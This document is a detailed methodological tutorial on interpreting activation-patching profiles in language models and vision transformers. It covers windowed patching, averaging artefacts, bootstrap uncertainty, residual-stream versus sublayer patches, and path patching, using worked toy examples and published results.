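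The two cases look different if one patches each layer separately and then adds up the effects within each window. With a single decisive layer, the sum gives the same plateau as the window. With three layers that only work together, the sum is zero. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda made this comparison for MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. Using noise and probability, as Meng and colleagues had, they found these peaks:

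| Window | Peak of the window curve relative to the peak of the summed curve |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

The curve for single layers had only a weak peak at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda conclude that windows tend to amplify weak localisation. They suggest this may happen because the restored layers jointly do something that none of them can do alone, or because restoring them together stops corrupted information from passing through the window.

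Measuring effects in probability could also explain part of the gap. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 8.5% in the corrupted run, and restoring each of five layers adds 0.4 to its logit, independently of the others. Restoring one layer then raises the probability by 3.7 points, and five such effects sum to 18.4. Restoring all five at once adds 2 to the logit and raises the probability by 32.2 points, which is 1.75 times the sum even though the layers don't interact. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda tried different measures, corruptions and window sizes and typically found a window peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. They advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects seem small.

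Windows also distort the ends of the curve, where there are fewer layers to restore. Hase and colleagues traced facts in GPT-J, whose layers they number from 1 to 28. With a window of ten, the point at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the point at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. They found that larger windows produce larger effects, which gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4. Many curves therefore peaked at layer 5, or at layer 24 near the other end. With smaller windows, these clusters of peaks moved out towards layers 1 and 28.

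Using only complete windows avoids the problem. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how vision-language models read values from bar charts, patches windows of two or four layers that always fit inside the model. For a window of w layers that starts at layer s in a model with L layers, it plots the effect at this depth:

```
centre depth = (s + (w − 1)/2) / (L − 1)
```

This formula uses the true centre, so it also removes the half-layer shift, but the curve stops short of both ends. With windows of ten layers in a 48-layer model, it would run from a depth of about 0.10 to 0.90. The paper adds that a larger effect for a window does not show that every layer in it performs the same operation.

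### Averages over prompts

Most published profiles are averages over hundreds of prompts, and the average can have a shape that no single prompt's profile has. Suppose ten prompts' profiles each have a single spike of height 1, each at a different layer from 10 to 19. Their average is a flat hump of height 0.1 across those layers. Ten profiles that all have that same flat hump would give the same average.

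Hase and colleagues instead recorded the layer at which the MLP curve peaks for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. The average curve had led earlier researchers to edit early to middle layers, and two popular editing methods change layers within the range 4 to 9. Many facts peaked elsewhere, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Some of the peaks in the lowest layers may be due to incomplete windows, since Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time by default, but this can't explain the peaks at layers 16 to 20.

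They also counted the facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak had an effect of at least half the maximum. Only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. Because of the window, this count is weak evidence of how many facts depend on a single layer and how many are spread over many. With a window of five, a fact that depended on one layer in the middle of the model would have a plateau of five points, the peak and four others, and would not qualify.

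A profile of averages can come with a histogram of peak layers, the layers where each prompt's effect is largest. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, records each prompt's peak layer and the size of the effect there, and uses the distribution of peak layers as its main evidence. The size is worth recording because even a nearly flat curve has a peak, and the location of that peak means very little.

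In their appendix, Meng and colleagues compare the mean of each prompt's best score with the best mean score at any one place, which gives an idea of how much an average hides. The score is the probability of the right answer after the patch. This probability is 8.47% with no patch and 27.0% in the clean run.

| Restored activations | Mean of each prompt's best score | Best mean score at one place |
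|---|---|---|
| One hidden state at the last subject token | 19.5% | 15.0%, around layer 15 |
| Ten MLP outputs | 23.6% | 15.0%, around layer 17 at the last subject token |
| Ten attention outputs | 19.4% | 16.5%, around layer 32 at the last token of the prompt |

In the first row, the 19.5% is the average effect when each prompt is measured at its own best layer, and the 15.0% is the highest average effect at any single layer. The 19.5% figure can't be smaller than the 15.0% figure, and the two would be equal only if one layer were the best for every prompt. The 4.5-point gap suggests that the best layer varies a good deal from prompt to prompt.

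But that gap is uncertain. The paper's main text gives an average gain of 8.7 points at layer 15, which would put the score at 17.2% instead of 15.0% and shrink the gap to 2.3 points. The mean of the best scores is also somewhat too high, because the largest of 48 values reflects chance variation as well as real effects. In the attention row, and apparently in the MLP row, the best score can come from any token position, so those gaps partly reflect differences between tokens.

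The average also depends on the mix of prompts. GPT-2 XL can complete "The capital city of Wales is called" with "Cardiff", which takes knowledge of a fact, and ".co." with "uk", which takes only a memorised string. With noise on one token, restoring the hidden state at that token helps up to a certain depth, after which restoring the last token helps instead. In a set of about 40 prompts, this handover came at roughly these layers:

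| Type of prompt | Layers of the handover |
|---|---|
| Memorised strings such as ".co.uk" | 7 to 13 |
| Stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" | 15 to 22 |
| Facts such as the capital of Wales | 25 to 35 |

An average over all three types would show a slow handover from layer 7 to layer 35, which does not happen in any of them. The set is small, and the memorised prompts are also easier for the model, so the difference may not come from the type of knowledge alone.

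If the profile shows recovery, the values depend on whether one divides by the total effect before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the total effect is 0.80 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, and a patch has an effect of 0.40 on the first and 0.03 on the second. The recoveries are 0.5 and 1.5, and their mean is 1.0, which looks like complete restoration. Dividing the summed patch effects by the summed total effects instead gives 0.43/0.82, or 0.52. Averaging the recoveries gives a prompt on which the corruption had almost no effect as much weight as any other. Researchers can reduce this distortion by excluding prompts with a very small total effect.

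### Confidence intervals and resampling

Meng and colleagues also plot their averages with 95% confidence intervals, which confirm that the peaks at the subject and at the last token stand out from the other layers. These intervals measure uncertainty about the mean, so they shrink as the number of prompts grows. If effects on single prompts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the interval for 1,000 prompts would extend only about 1.5 points either side of the mean. The band around the curve can therefore be narrow even when the layer with the largest effect varies widely from prompt to prompt.

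In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) examine how much effects vary between prompts. They computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small for edges, the connections between one component's output and another's input. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and with gradient-based estimates it often exceeded the mean. They did not measure whole layers, whose effects may vary less because each layer contains many components.

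If layers varied as much as edges, locating a peak exactly would take many prompts. Suppose the mean recovery over 100 prompts is 0.50 at layer 15 and 0.48 at layer 16, with a standard deviation of 0.25 at both. Each mean has a 95% interval of about ±0.05, so the two intervals mostly overlap. Comparing the layers prompt by prompt is more precise, because a prompt with a large effect at one layer tends to have a large effect at the next. If the effects at the two layers have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.011. The difference of 0.02 is then 1.8 standard errors, slightly too small for the usual 95% threshold.

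Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrap resampling, which means drawing a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement and repeating the whole analysis, at least 100 times. For a profile, one can record the peak layer of each resampled average curve. If the peak is at layer 15 in 40% of the samples and at layer 14 or 16 in most of the others, the data support a peak around layer 15, but not at layer 15 specifically.

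Selecting the most important parts of a model can give unstable results. One study used gradient-based estimates to find circuits (sets of important edges) and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Across models and tasks, circuits from resampled prompts had a mean overlap of 0.561, well below the 0.8 that the study tentatively proposes as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Part of this instability comes from the gradient estimates and from the cut-off between important and unimportant edges. An exact per-layer curve has neither problem, but small changes in the data can still change which layer has the highest value.

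Paraphrased prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.799, but wording may still matter. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, and they doubt that one circuit can cover a task that people can phrase in countless ways. If they are right, more prompts from the same template will narrow the confidence interval without making the profile hold for other wordings.

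The plotted curve also varies with the prompts that supply the activations. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) repeated a patching experiment with three different pairings of prompts. In each of the twelve cells, the statistical significance of the effect was the same under all three pairings, but the heights changed. Layer 45 was level with layer 42 in two pairings and well below it in the third. The paper concludes that "no pairing supports naming a peak layer".

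### Colour scales, layer numbers and relative depth

Two heatmaps are only comparable if they use the same colour scale. In Meng and colleagues' averages, the largest effect at the last subject token is 8.7 points for single hidden states, 6.6 for windows of MLP outputs and 1.6 for windows of attention outputs. If each heatmap's scale ran from zero to its own maximum, all three would have an equally dark spot, but on a shared scale the attention effects would be faint. Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum also produces a dark spot in one that contains only noise.

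Negative effects need their own colour, because on a scale that starts at zero they would look the same as no effect. For example, Meng and colleagues found that in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, restoring hidden states before the last subject token lowers the probability of the right answer.

The same layer number can refer to different places in different papers. Meng and colleagues count layers from 0, while Hase and colleagues count from 1. Some researchers patch the residual stream after a layer, while *Negative Before Positive* patches it before the layer. The vector that leaves layer 14 is the one that enters layer 15, so the same patch can be plotted at 14 or 15. A shift of one layer doesn't matter for a broad hump, but it does matter for a claim about one particular layer.

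To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often plot effects against relative depth, which is l/(L − 1) for layers numbered from 0. Layer 15 of GPT-2 XL has a relative depth of 0.32, which corresponds to layer 8 or 9 of the 28 layers in GPT-J. The window also has to scale with the number of layers. Ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of GPT-J, so a ten-layer window smooths the GPT-J curve much more and makes its hump look relatively wider. Hase and colleagues used windows of five layers for GPT-J (18%) and ten for GPT-2 XL (21%), which makes their curves fairly comparable.

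Relative depth also assumes that a deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers. That may be false for steps that take a fixed number of layers. If combining the tokens of a name takes the first six layers, this step ends at a relative depth of 0.19 in a 28-layer model and 0.11 in a 48-layer one. The peaks would then not line up, even though both models finish the step at the same layer.

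Some authors go further and average over bands of depth. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) summarises a 48-layer version of Qwen2.5 by thirds. Patches in the early third recovered 73.1% of failed examples, those in the middle third 71.1%, and those in the late third 42.3%. Recovery drops in the late layers, but these averages can't show whether it peaks somewhere in the first 32 layers. Patches with random activations recovered 20.5%, more than expected, so the three percentages are easier to compare with one another than to interpret as the size of an effect.

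It is safer to look at each model's curve before averaging over models. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched single layers in several models and found no layer or band of layers that stood out. In one model, StableLM-2, recovery was at or above 1 at every layer, including the first, for every prompt type. The paper traced this to a fault in how its code patched that model and excluded the result. If the results had been averaged over all the models, the fault could have looked like a moderate effect at every depth.

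## Profiles of the residual stream

Many profiles come from patching the residual stream, which also inserts whatever earlier layers wrote at the patched position. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component patched in layer N "has seen clean versions of every component" in earlier layers. A curve of these patches' effects shows where the information that decides the answer is at each depth, but it gives much less evidence about which layer produced that information.

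### Replacing the state at every position

The clearest case is a patch that replaces the vectors at all token positions at once. Let H(l) be the full set of vectors after layer l, and F the function that the next layer computes with its fixed weights. With layers numbered from 0 to L−1, the patched run goes like this:

```
at the patch:           H_patched(l)   = H_clean(l)
one layer later:        H_patched(l+1) = F(H_patched(l)) = F(H_clean(l)) = H_clean(l+1)
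and so on, up to:       H_patched(L−1) = H_clean(L−1)
so the output is:       M(patched)     = M(clean)

recovery = (M(clean) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted)) = 1
```

The only input to the later layers is the residual stream, so after the patch the corrupted prompt can't affect the output. This is true for every layer l, and the profile is therefore a flat line at 1. The proof doesn't depend on the task or on what the model has learned, so a network with random weights would give the same line, as long as the two prompts produce different outputs.

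Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove the same property and test it with two unrelated questions. They stored the residual stream from "What is the capital of Australia?" and inserted it into a run on "What language is spoken in France?". The patched model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. The KL divergence between its output distribution and that of the Australia run was exactly zero at all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M and all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

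A patch that covers most of the relevant positions comes close to this limit. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swaps names in a prompt and measures how far a patch restores the model's preference for the correct description. Patching the names, descriptions and certain marker tokens together gave a restoration score of at least 0.86 at every layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the stream only at the last token before the model's choice, on the grounds that "residual propagation makes all-position patching uninformative".

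### The flat curve in TabPFN

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report a flat curve of this kind in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer for tables that reads a set of labelled rows and a new row, then predicts the new row's label. The regression version has 18 layers. In one of their tasks, each row has three random features a, b and c, and the label is a·b + c. They corrupted b, replaced the "full residual stream" after one layer at a time, and recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer. They describe this as consistent with a "highly distributed representation" that preserves enough information for the correct prediction throughout the network.

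Whether the curve supports that reading depends on which positions they replaced. Their formula for this experiment sets the whole state H after layer l to its clean value and has no position index, while their formula for a finer experiment in the same appendix has one. They therefore seem to have replaced every position, in which case the architecture guarantees the result. Like any network without a route around the stream, this one preserves enough information at every depth. A model that kept everything in a single position would have produced the same curve. The experiment is still a useful check on the code, because a value far from 100% would have revealed a bug.

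Their finer experiments suggest that the information is quite localised in this task. They patched the output of the attention between features, one block of features at a time. In layers 0 to 4, the block for b had the largest effect, recovering more than 100%. The block for a recovered about 55%, and the block for c almost nothing. The block for the label started near zero, overtook b by layer 13 and reached about 100% at layer 17. In another experiment with a single test row, only one of 265 sequence positions, the one for the test label, restored the prediction.

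"Distributed" might better describe their other task, in which the label is the square of the sum of 50 features. No single feature block recovered much at any layer. But the corruption shifted ten features at once, spread across several blocks, so restoring one block would leave most of the corruption in place even if the model processed each feature separately.

### A lookup in layer 2 and a copy in layer 4

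Patches at single positions are more informative. Consider a model with six layers, a one-token subject S and a last token T, where the two prompts differ only in S. The model does two things:

1. In layer 2, the MLP at S looks up a fact about the subject and adds it to the stream.
2. In layer 4, attention copies the fact from S to T, where the model reads out its answer.

These are the recoveries for a patch at either position:

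| Patch after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery at S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery at T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the clean vector is patched in at S after layer 0 or 1, it identifies the right subject, so the MLP in layer 2 looks up the right fact. After layer 2 or 3, the clean vector already contains the fact. In both cases, layer 4 copies the right fact to T and recovery is 1. Patching S after layer 4 has no effect, because T already has the wrong fact and no later layer reads S. At T, the clean and corrupted vectors are identical until layer 4, so an earlier patch changes nothing.

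The curves show only the copy in layer 4, not the lookup. They would be the same if the lookup took place in layer 0, 1 or 3 instead, or if attention copied only the subject's identity in layer 4 and the MLP at T looked up the fact in layer 5. A reader therefore can't tell from these curves in which layer, or even at which token, the model retrieved the fact.

An MLP reads only the vector at its own position, so if that vector is clean before the MLP, it is clean afterwards. Patching one position just before the MLP therefore produces the same run as patching it just after. *Temporal Preference Concepts* lists both places among those it patches, and for a single position the two curves must coincide.

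The recovery curve for a single position can't change from one layer to the next without attention. Recovery can rise when attention brings in information that differs between the two runs. It can fall when attention copies information to other positions, because a patch after that layer comes too late to correct the copy. An MLP can affect the size of such a change but can't cause one alone.

### Handovers in real models

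The indirect object task shows the same pattern in GPT-2 small. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses eight prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The corrupted version changes the second "John" to "Mary", and the average logit difference drops from 3.55 to −3.55. In the early layers, restoring the residual stream at this second name recovers nearly all of the difference. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token.

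In the notebook, patching heads separately shows that heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 have large effects. They help detect the repeated name at the second name, in layers where the curve for that position is still flat. The change at layers 7 and 8 comes from the S-inhibition heads, which carry the result to the last token.

When recovery is high at the last token after layer 8, the patched vector mainly carries information about which name occurs twice, rather than "Mary" itself. Name movers in later layers use this information to find the other name and copy it from earlier in the sentence, where it is the same in both prompts. A recovery of 1 means that the patched vector is enough to produce the answer when combined with the rest of the corrupted run, even if the vector doesn't contain the answer.

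Some handovers take longer. In *Deneb-Vritra*, patches at the name tokens restored the following shares on one set of prompts:

| Patch after layer | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration at the names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The information moves to the marker tokens mostly in layers 13 to 16. Restoring the markers before layer 13 has no effect, because the next few layers copy information from the names into them again, and the names are still corrupted. Clean information in a patched vector therefore has no visible effect if later layers overwrite it.

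*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how a Llama model adds numbers to weekdays, months and hours, and examines whether the model computes the answer where it appears. In the weekday task, residual patches show the answer at the last token at layer 18, but the model could have either computed it there or copied it from another token. Patches for the separate inputs show that the number reaches the last token at layer 15, followed by the weekday, and then the result appears around layer 18. This order suggests that the model combines the two inputs at the last token.

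### Subjects with several tokens

Unlike in the six-layer example, recovery at the subject doesn't start at 1 in factual recall, because most names have several tokens and the corruption changes all of them. Suppose "Space Needle" is two tokens, S1 and S2, and the model needs both to recognise the building. Attention in layer 1 copies "Space" from S1 to S2, and the rest is as before, with the lookup at S2.

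| Patch after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery at S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery at S2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery at S1 and S2 together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery at T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After layer 0, the clean vector at S2 encodes only "Needle", and layer 1 adds a corrupted version of "Space". After layer 1, the clean vector encodes both words, so patching S2 alone is enough. The curve for S2 rises because attention has combined the full name at that position. The lookup in layer 2 again does not show up in the curve.

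If a name has more tokens, or attention gathers them over several layers, the rise is gradual and can look as if the model were slowly retrieving the fact. One way to check is to patch all the subject's tokens together. In the table, this removes the rise and keeps the drop. If a rise remains in a real model, something other than gathering the name's tokens must contribute to it.

### The early and late sites in GPT-2 XL

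Meng and colleagues' heatmap of GPT-2 XL shows both kinds of change. At the last subject token, the curve peaks at layer 15, where a patch recovers 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost to the noise, or 47%. In the last layers, the effects are strongest at the last token of the prompt, a region they call the late site.

On the account above, the curve at the last subject token rises while that token gathers information from the rest of the name, and falls as attention carries information to later tokens. In the average over prompts, the second process overtakes the first at roughly layer 15. The peak is good evidence that a middle-layer vector at the last subject token holds much of the information the model needs, but it doesn't show that layer 15 retrieved the fact.

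Restoring one vector at the last subject token recovers only about 60% of the lost probability on average, even at each prompt's best layer. The remaining information may be at other subject tokens, as with "Mitsubishi Electric", or the model may have already copied it to later positions.

The map is compatible with Meng and colleagues' proposal that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the fact and attention later copies it to the last token. But it is also compatible with the lookup happening elsewhere, because an MLP can't by itself change the curve at its own position. Meng and colleagues' evidence for the MLPs' role comes from their separate experiments with MLP and attention outputs.

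Part of the late site is guaranteed, because restoring the vector used to compute the prediction always restores the full effect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this guarantee to test its code. In its model, a patch after the final layer, 23, recovers exactly 1.000 of the effect. A patch after layer 22 recovers 0.975 on one task and 0.984 on another. The paper treats the layer-22 patch as the informative one, though the single remaining layer has little opportunity to undo it.

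The other end of the profile is similarly constrained because, before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the corrupted tokens, so patching any other position has no effect. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) finds that in a ten-layer model, patching corrupted positions at layer 0 has about 20 times the effect of patching clean positions, and that nearly all effects are at the prediction position by the late layers. Some shift of this kind must occur in any transformer that reads its answer from a clean position, but the depth and speed of the shift differ between models.

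### Why the effects don't add up

Patches to the residual stream at successive layers restore the same information, so the layers' effects are not shares of a total. In the first six-layer example, recovery is 1 at S after each of four layers and 1 at T after each of two. These values sum to 6, although the model retrieved one fact and copied it once.

Suppose we insert six layers that do nothing between the lookup and the copy. The longer model computes the same answer, but the summed recovery at S rises from 4 to 10 because each added layer scores 1, as much as the layer with the lookup. The area under a residual-stream curve therefore reflects the number of layers for which the information stays at a position, and does not measure how much computation the layers do there.

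For the same reason, the effects at the two sites in GPT-2 XL overlap. The best vector at the last subject token recovers 47% of the effect on average, and the final vector at the last token recovers 100%. Adding these to get 147% counts much of the same information twice, once before it moved and once after.

The changes between layers do add up. If R(l) is the recovery at the last token after layer l, and that token is the same in both prompts, then R is 0 before the first layer and 1 after the last:

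```
[R(0) − 0] + [R(1) − R(0)] + ... + [R(L−1) − R(L−2)] = R(L−1) = 1
```

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) locates the read-out at the layer where recovery increases most, rather than where it is highest. In a task where the model compares numbers, this is layer 20, where recovery at the last token rises from 0.09 to 0.55. Later layers may well have higher values simply because they retain what layer 20 added.

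Even these steps only divide credit for the information's arrival among the layers. A step can be negative, and when the answer needs two pieces of information, most of the credit goes to whichever arrives last. In the weekday task of *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the number reaches the last token before the weekday does. If the two prompts differed in both, the model would still copy the wrong weekday after a patch made right after the number arrived. Recovery would stay low until the weekday arrived, so the number's earlier transfer would get almost no credit.

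### Counting objects in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles and assigns each a token position. Unlike in a language model, attention can move information between positions in either direction. An extra position, the CLS token, gathers information from the tiles, and the model computes its answer from that position.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten objects in simple images. Each object was a one-tile square or a three-tile rectangle. The model reached 100% test accuracy. In their main example, the clean image contains a square A and a rectangle B, and the corrupted image contains only A. Huang and Chang patched activations one layer at a time, both from clean to corrupted and from corrupted to clean, and measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of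 "1".

They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from one token at a time. For the probes, they drew object tokens at random, so A and B share the same results:

| Token | Where a patch changes the count | Where a probe can read the count |
|---|---|---|
| Object B, present only in the clean image | Early layers | Weakly in the middle layers, above 90% accuracy in the final ones |
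| Object A, present in both images | Middle layers | Same as for B |
| CLS token | Final layers | Above 90% from the middle layers on |

The experimental setup guarantees two of the three patching results at the ends of the network. The images differ only at B's tiles, so restoring all of those tiles before the first layer recovers the clean image. The model computes its answer from the CLS token, so patching in that token's clean value after the last layer produces the clean answer.

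The result for A is more surprising because A looks the same in both images. Inserting its middle-layer activation from the two-object image still changes the model's answer from 1 to 2, so the activation must contain something that attention brought in from the rest of the image. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports a similar case in language models. It adds an attack text to an otherwise unchanged prompt and finds effects at the last subject token in the earlier layers, even though the subject is the same in both runs.

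With more objects, patches at object tokens often restored only part of the count. In one test, the clean image had a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8. Patching one of the squares as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares raised it to 4. Replacing every position would have given 4 at any layer, so the rest of the count must depend on the other tokens. This comparison is better evidence of a distributed representation than a flat curve from a full-state patch, because the partial patches could have restored the full count but did not.

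A probe can sometimes read the count from tokens where patching has no effect. In the final layers, this happens with the object tokens, presumably because the model no longer uses them. In the middle layers, it happens with the CLS token. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information from the tiles into that token. If so, the CLS token gets overwritten, just as the marker tokens did in *Deneb-Vritra*. A value near zero in a residual-stream profile therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

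The opposite mismatch, in which A's middle-layer token affects the answer but a probe reads the count from it only weakly, is less striking. The probe had to distinguish ten possible counts, whereas the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A token could carry a rough signal that the image has more objects, which would be enough for the patch but not for the probe. The partial counts with three and four objects fit this explanation. Huang and Chang saw the same patching patterns in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model, and they call their account of how the count moves through the network preliminary.

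## Profiles of attention and MLP outputs

Instead of replacing the whole residual stream, a researcher can replace only what one block adds to it. For the MLP in layer l, the stream after the patch is:

```
h_patched(l) = h_corrupted(l) + [m_clean(l) − m_corrupted(l)]
```

Patching an attention or MLP block's output from the clean run into the corrupted run leaves everything that earlier layers wrote at that position corrupted. A block whose output is the same in both runs has an effect of exactly zero, even if the residual stream carries important information past it. A profile of these patches therefore measures the effect of what each block adds, not of everything the stream contains at that depth.

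In the six-layer model from the previous section, the MLP in layer 2 looks up a fact at the subject S, and attention in layer 4 copies it to the last token T. These are the recoveries for both kinds of patch:

| Patch at layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP output at S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual stream at T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
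| Attention output at T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Attention outputs at S and MLP outputs at T score 0 at every layer. These profiles have single spikes where the residual curves had plateaus. They also show the lookup at layer 2, which the residual curves did not show.

Patching sublayers also distinguishes two models with identical residual curves. Suppose that in one model, attention in layer 4 copies only the subject's identity, and the layer 5 MLP looks up the fact at T. The MLP curve at S is then flat at 0, and the one at T spikes at layer 5. The attention curve at T is the same in both models.

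### What a spike leaves open

In both models, restoring the attention output in layer 4 fully recovers the answer, although attention does not look up the fact in either. In the original model, attention passes on a fact that has already been looked up, while in the variant it supplies the subject's identity, which the MLP in layer 5 needs as input.

A spike at an MLP is just as ambiguous. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 converts the subject's name into an internal code for the building, and the MLP in layer 2 can retrieve the fact only from that code. Restoring the output of layer 1 gives layer 2 the right code, so both layers have a recovery of 1, even though only layer 2 retrieved the fact. A high value at a block can therefore mean that the block computed the answer, prepared an input for a later block, or passed on what it received.

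*Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the place where information starts to affect the output from its source in the model's parameters. The paper uses activation patching to find that place, which may be a module that only routes or combines information, and interventions on the weights to find the source.

### The first MLP

Profiles of GPT-2 often have a large effect at the first MLP, at the tokens that differ between the two prompts. A common explanation is that this MLP acts as an extension of the embedding. Early in the network, the vector at a position mostly represents the token itself, and the MLP can turn it into a richer description of the word, which later layers read along with, or instead of, the original embedding. Restoring the MLP's output would then be almost the same as restoring the word in the prompt, so it would have a large effect on any task in which the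 word matters.

Results from the indirect object task fit this explanation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) knocked out MLPs in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with random names. The model still did the task well when they knocked out any one MLP other than the first. It failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first, so the later MLPs together matter too.

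In another test, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, applied the matrix that a name mover head uses to copy information, and converted the result to logits. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads, in layers 9 and 10, can therefore copy a name from the form it has after the first MLP. But the stream there also contains the original embedding, so the test doesn't isolate what the MLP added.

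### Operands and results in arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar early effect in GPT-J, and their experiments help distinguish the possible meanings of a spike. They gave the model questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?", preceded by two worked examples. For each of the four arithmetic operations and six wordings, they generated 50 pairs of prompts with different numbers. They then copied the output of one attention block or MLP at a time from one prompt to the other.

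The effects were concentrated in three kinds of places:

- the first MLP at the tokens of the two operands
- attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18
- MLPs at the last token around layer 20

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that attention carries the operands to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result. They consider the effect at the first MLP unsurprising, because that MLP probably shapes the representation of the numbers that later layers use.

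To test their account, they repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a block's output does nothing if that output represents only the result, but can still affect the model's output if it represents the operands. The effect at the first MLP remained, as expected if that MLP encodes the operands, while the effect of the late MLPs fell sharply.

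Part of that fall comes from the measure. If r is the result of the prompt that supplies the activation and r′ the result of the prompt that receives it, the indirect effect is:

```
IE = ½ · [ (P_patched(r) − P(r)) / P(r)  +  (P(r′) − P_patched(r′)) / P_patched(r′) ]
```

A patch that doubles the probability of r and halves that of r′ scores 1. If r and r′ are the same result and the patch doubles its probability, the two terms partly cancel and the patch scores only 0.25. The curve heights in the two experiments are therefore not comparable.

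The positions of the peaks are better evidence. The largest MLP effects at the last token were in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, and in layers 14 to 18 when the results were the same. The attention curve peaked at layer 13 in both cases. This supports the view that attention carries operands and that the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 add information about the result. But layers 14 to 18 could still do much of the calculation, with layers 19 and 20 finishing it.

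The ratio in this measure exaggerates peaks (see the section on computing effects), but Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions using differences in log probability. They also fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions with three operands. Its accuracy rose to about 40%, and the MLP effect at the last token appeared only after this training. This strengthens the evidence that the late MLPs are involved in calculation, although fine-tuning also changes many other things in a model.

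### Direct and routed effects

We can also study a block's contribution by tracing how its effect reaches the output. A block at the last token can affect the logits directly, because it adds its output to the residual stream from which the model computes them. It can also affect them indirectly, by changing what later blocks compute. Plain patching measures both effects together.

In the six-layer model, the MLP at S has no direct effect because the model reads its answer from T. The MLP's whole effect passes through attention in layer 4. The attention curve is the same in the original model and in the variant with the lookup in layer 5, but the effect of the layer 4 attention block is entirely direct in the original and passes entirely through the MLP at T in the variant.

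Here, "direct" means that a block's effect bypasses the blocks after it. This differs from Pearl's direct effect of an input, which bypasses the chosen mediator.

Heimersheim and Nanda give another pair of cases that plain patching can't distinguish. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens its signal.

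### Path patching

Path patching measures each route separately. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes through a network. Their running example has two blocks, f0 and f1, whose outputs are added to the stream:

```
A(x) = f0(x) + x
G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)
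```

Writing out G in full gives four copies of the input, one for each route to the output:

```
G = f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0
```

A researcher can now give one copy the corrupted input and leave the others clean. Suppose f0 doubles its input, f1 squares its input, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The clean output is 12 and the corrupted output is 0.

| Route with the corrupted input | Output | Drop |
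|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output (x0) | 11 | 1 |
| Through f0 only (x1) | 10 | 2 |
| Through f1 only (x2) | 7 | 5 |
| Through f0, then f1 (x3) | 4 | 8 |

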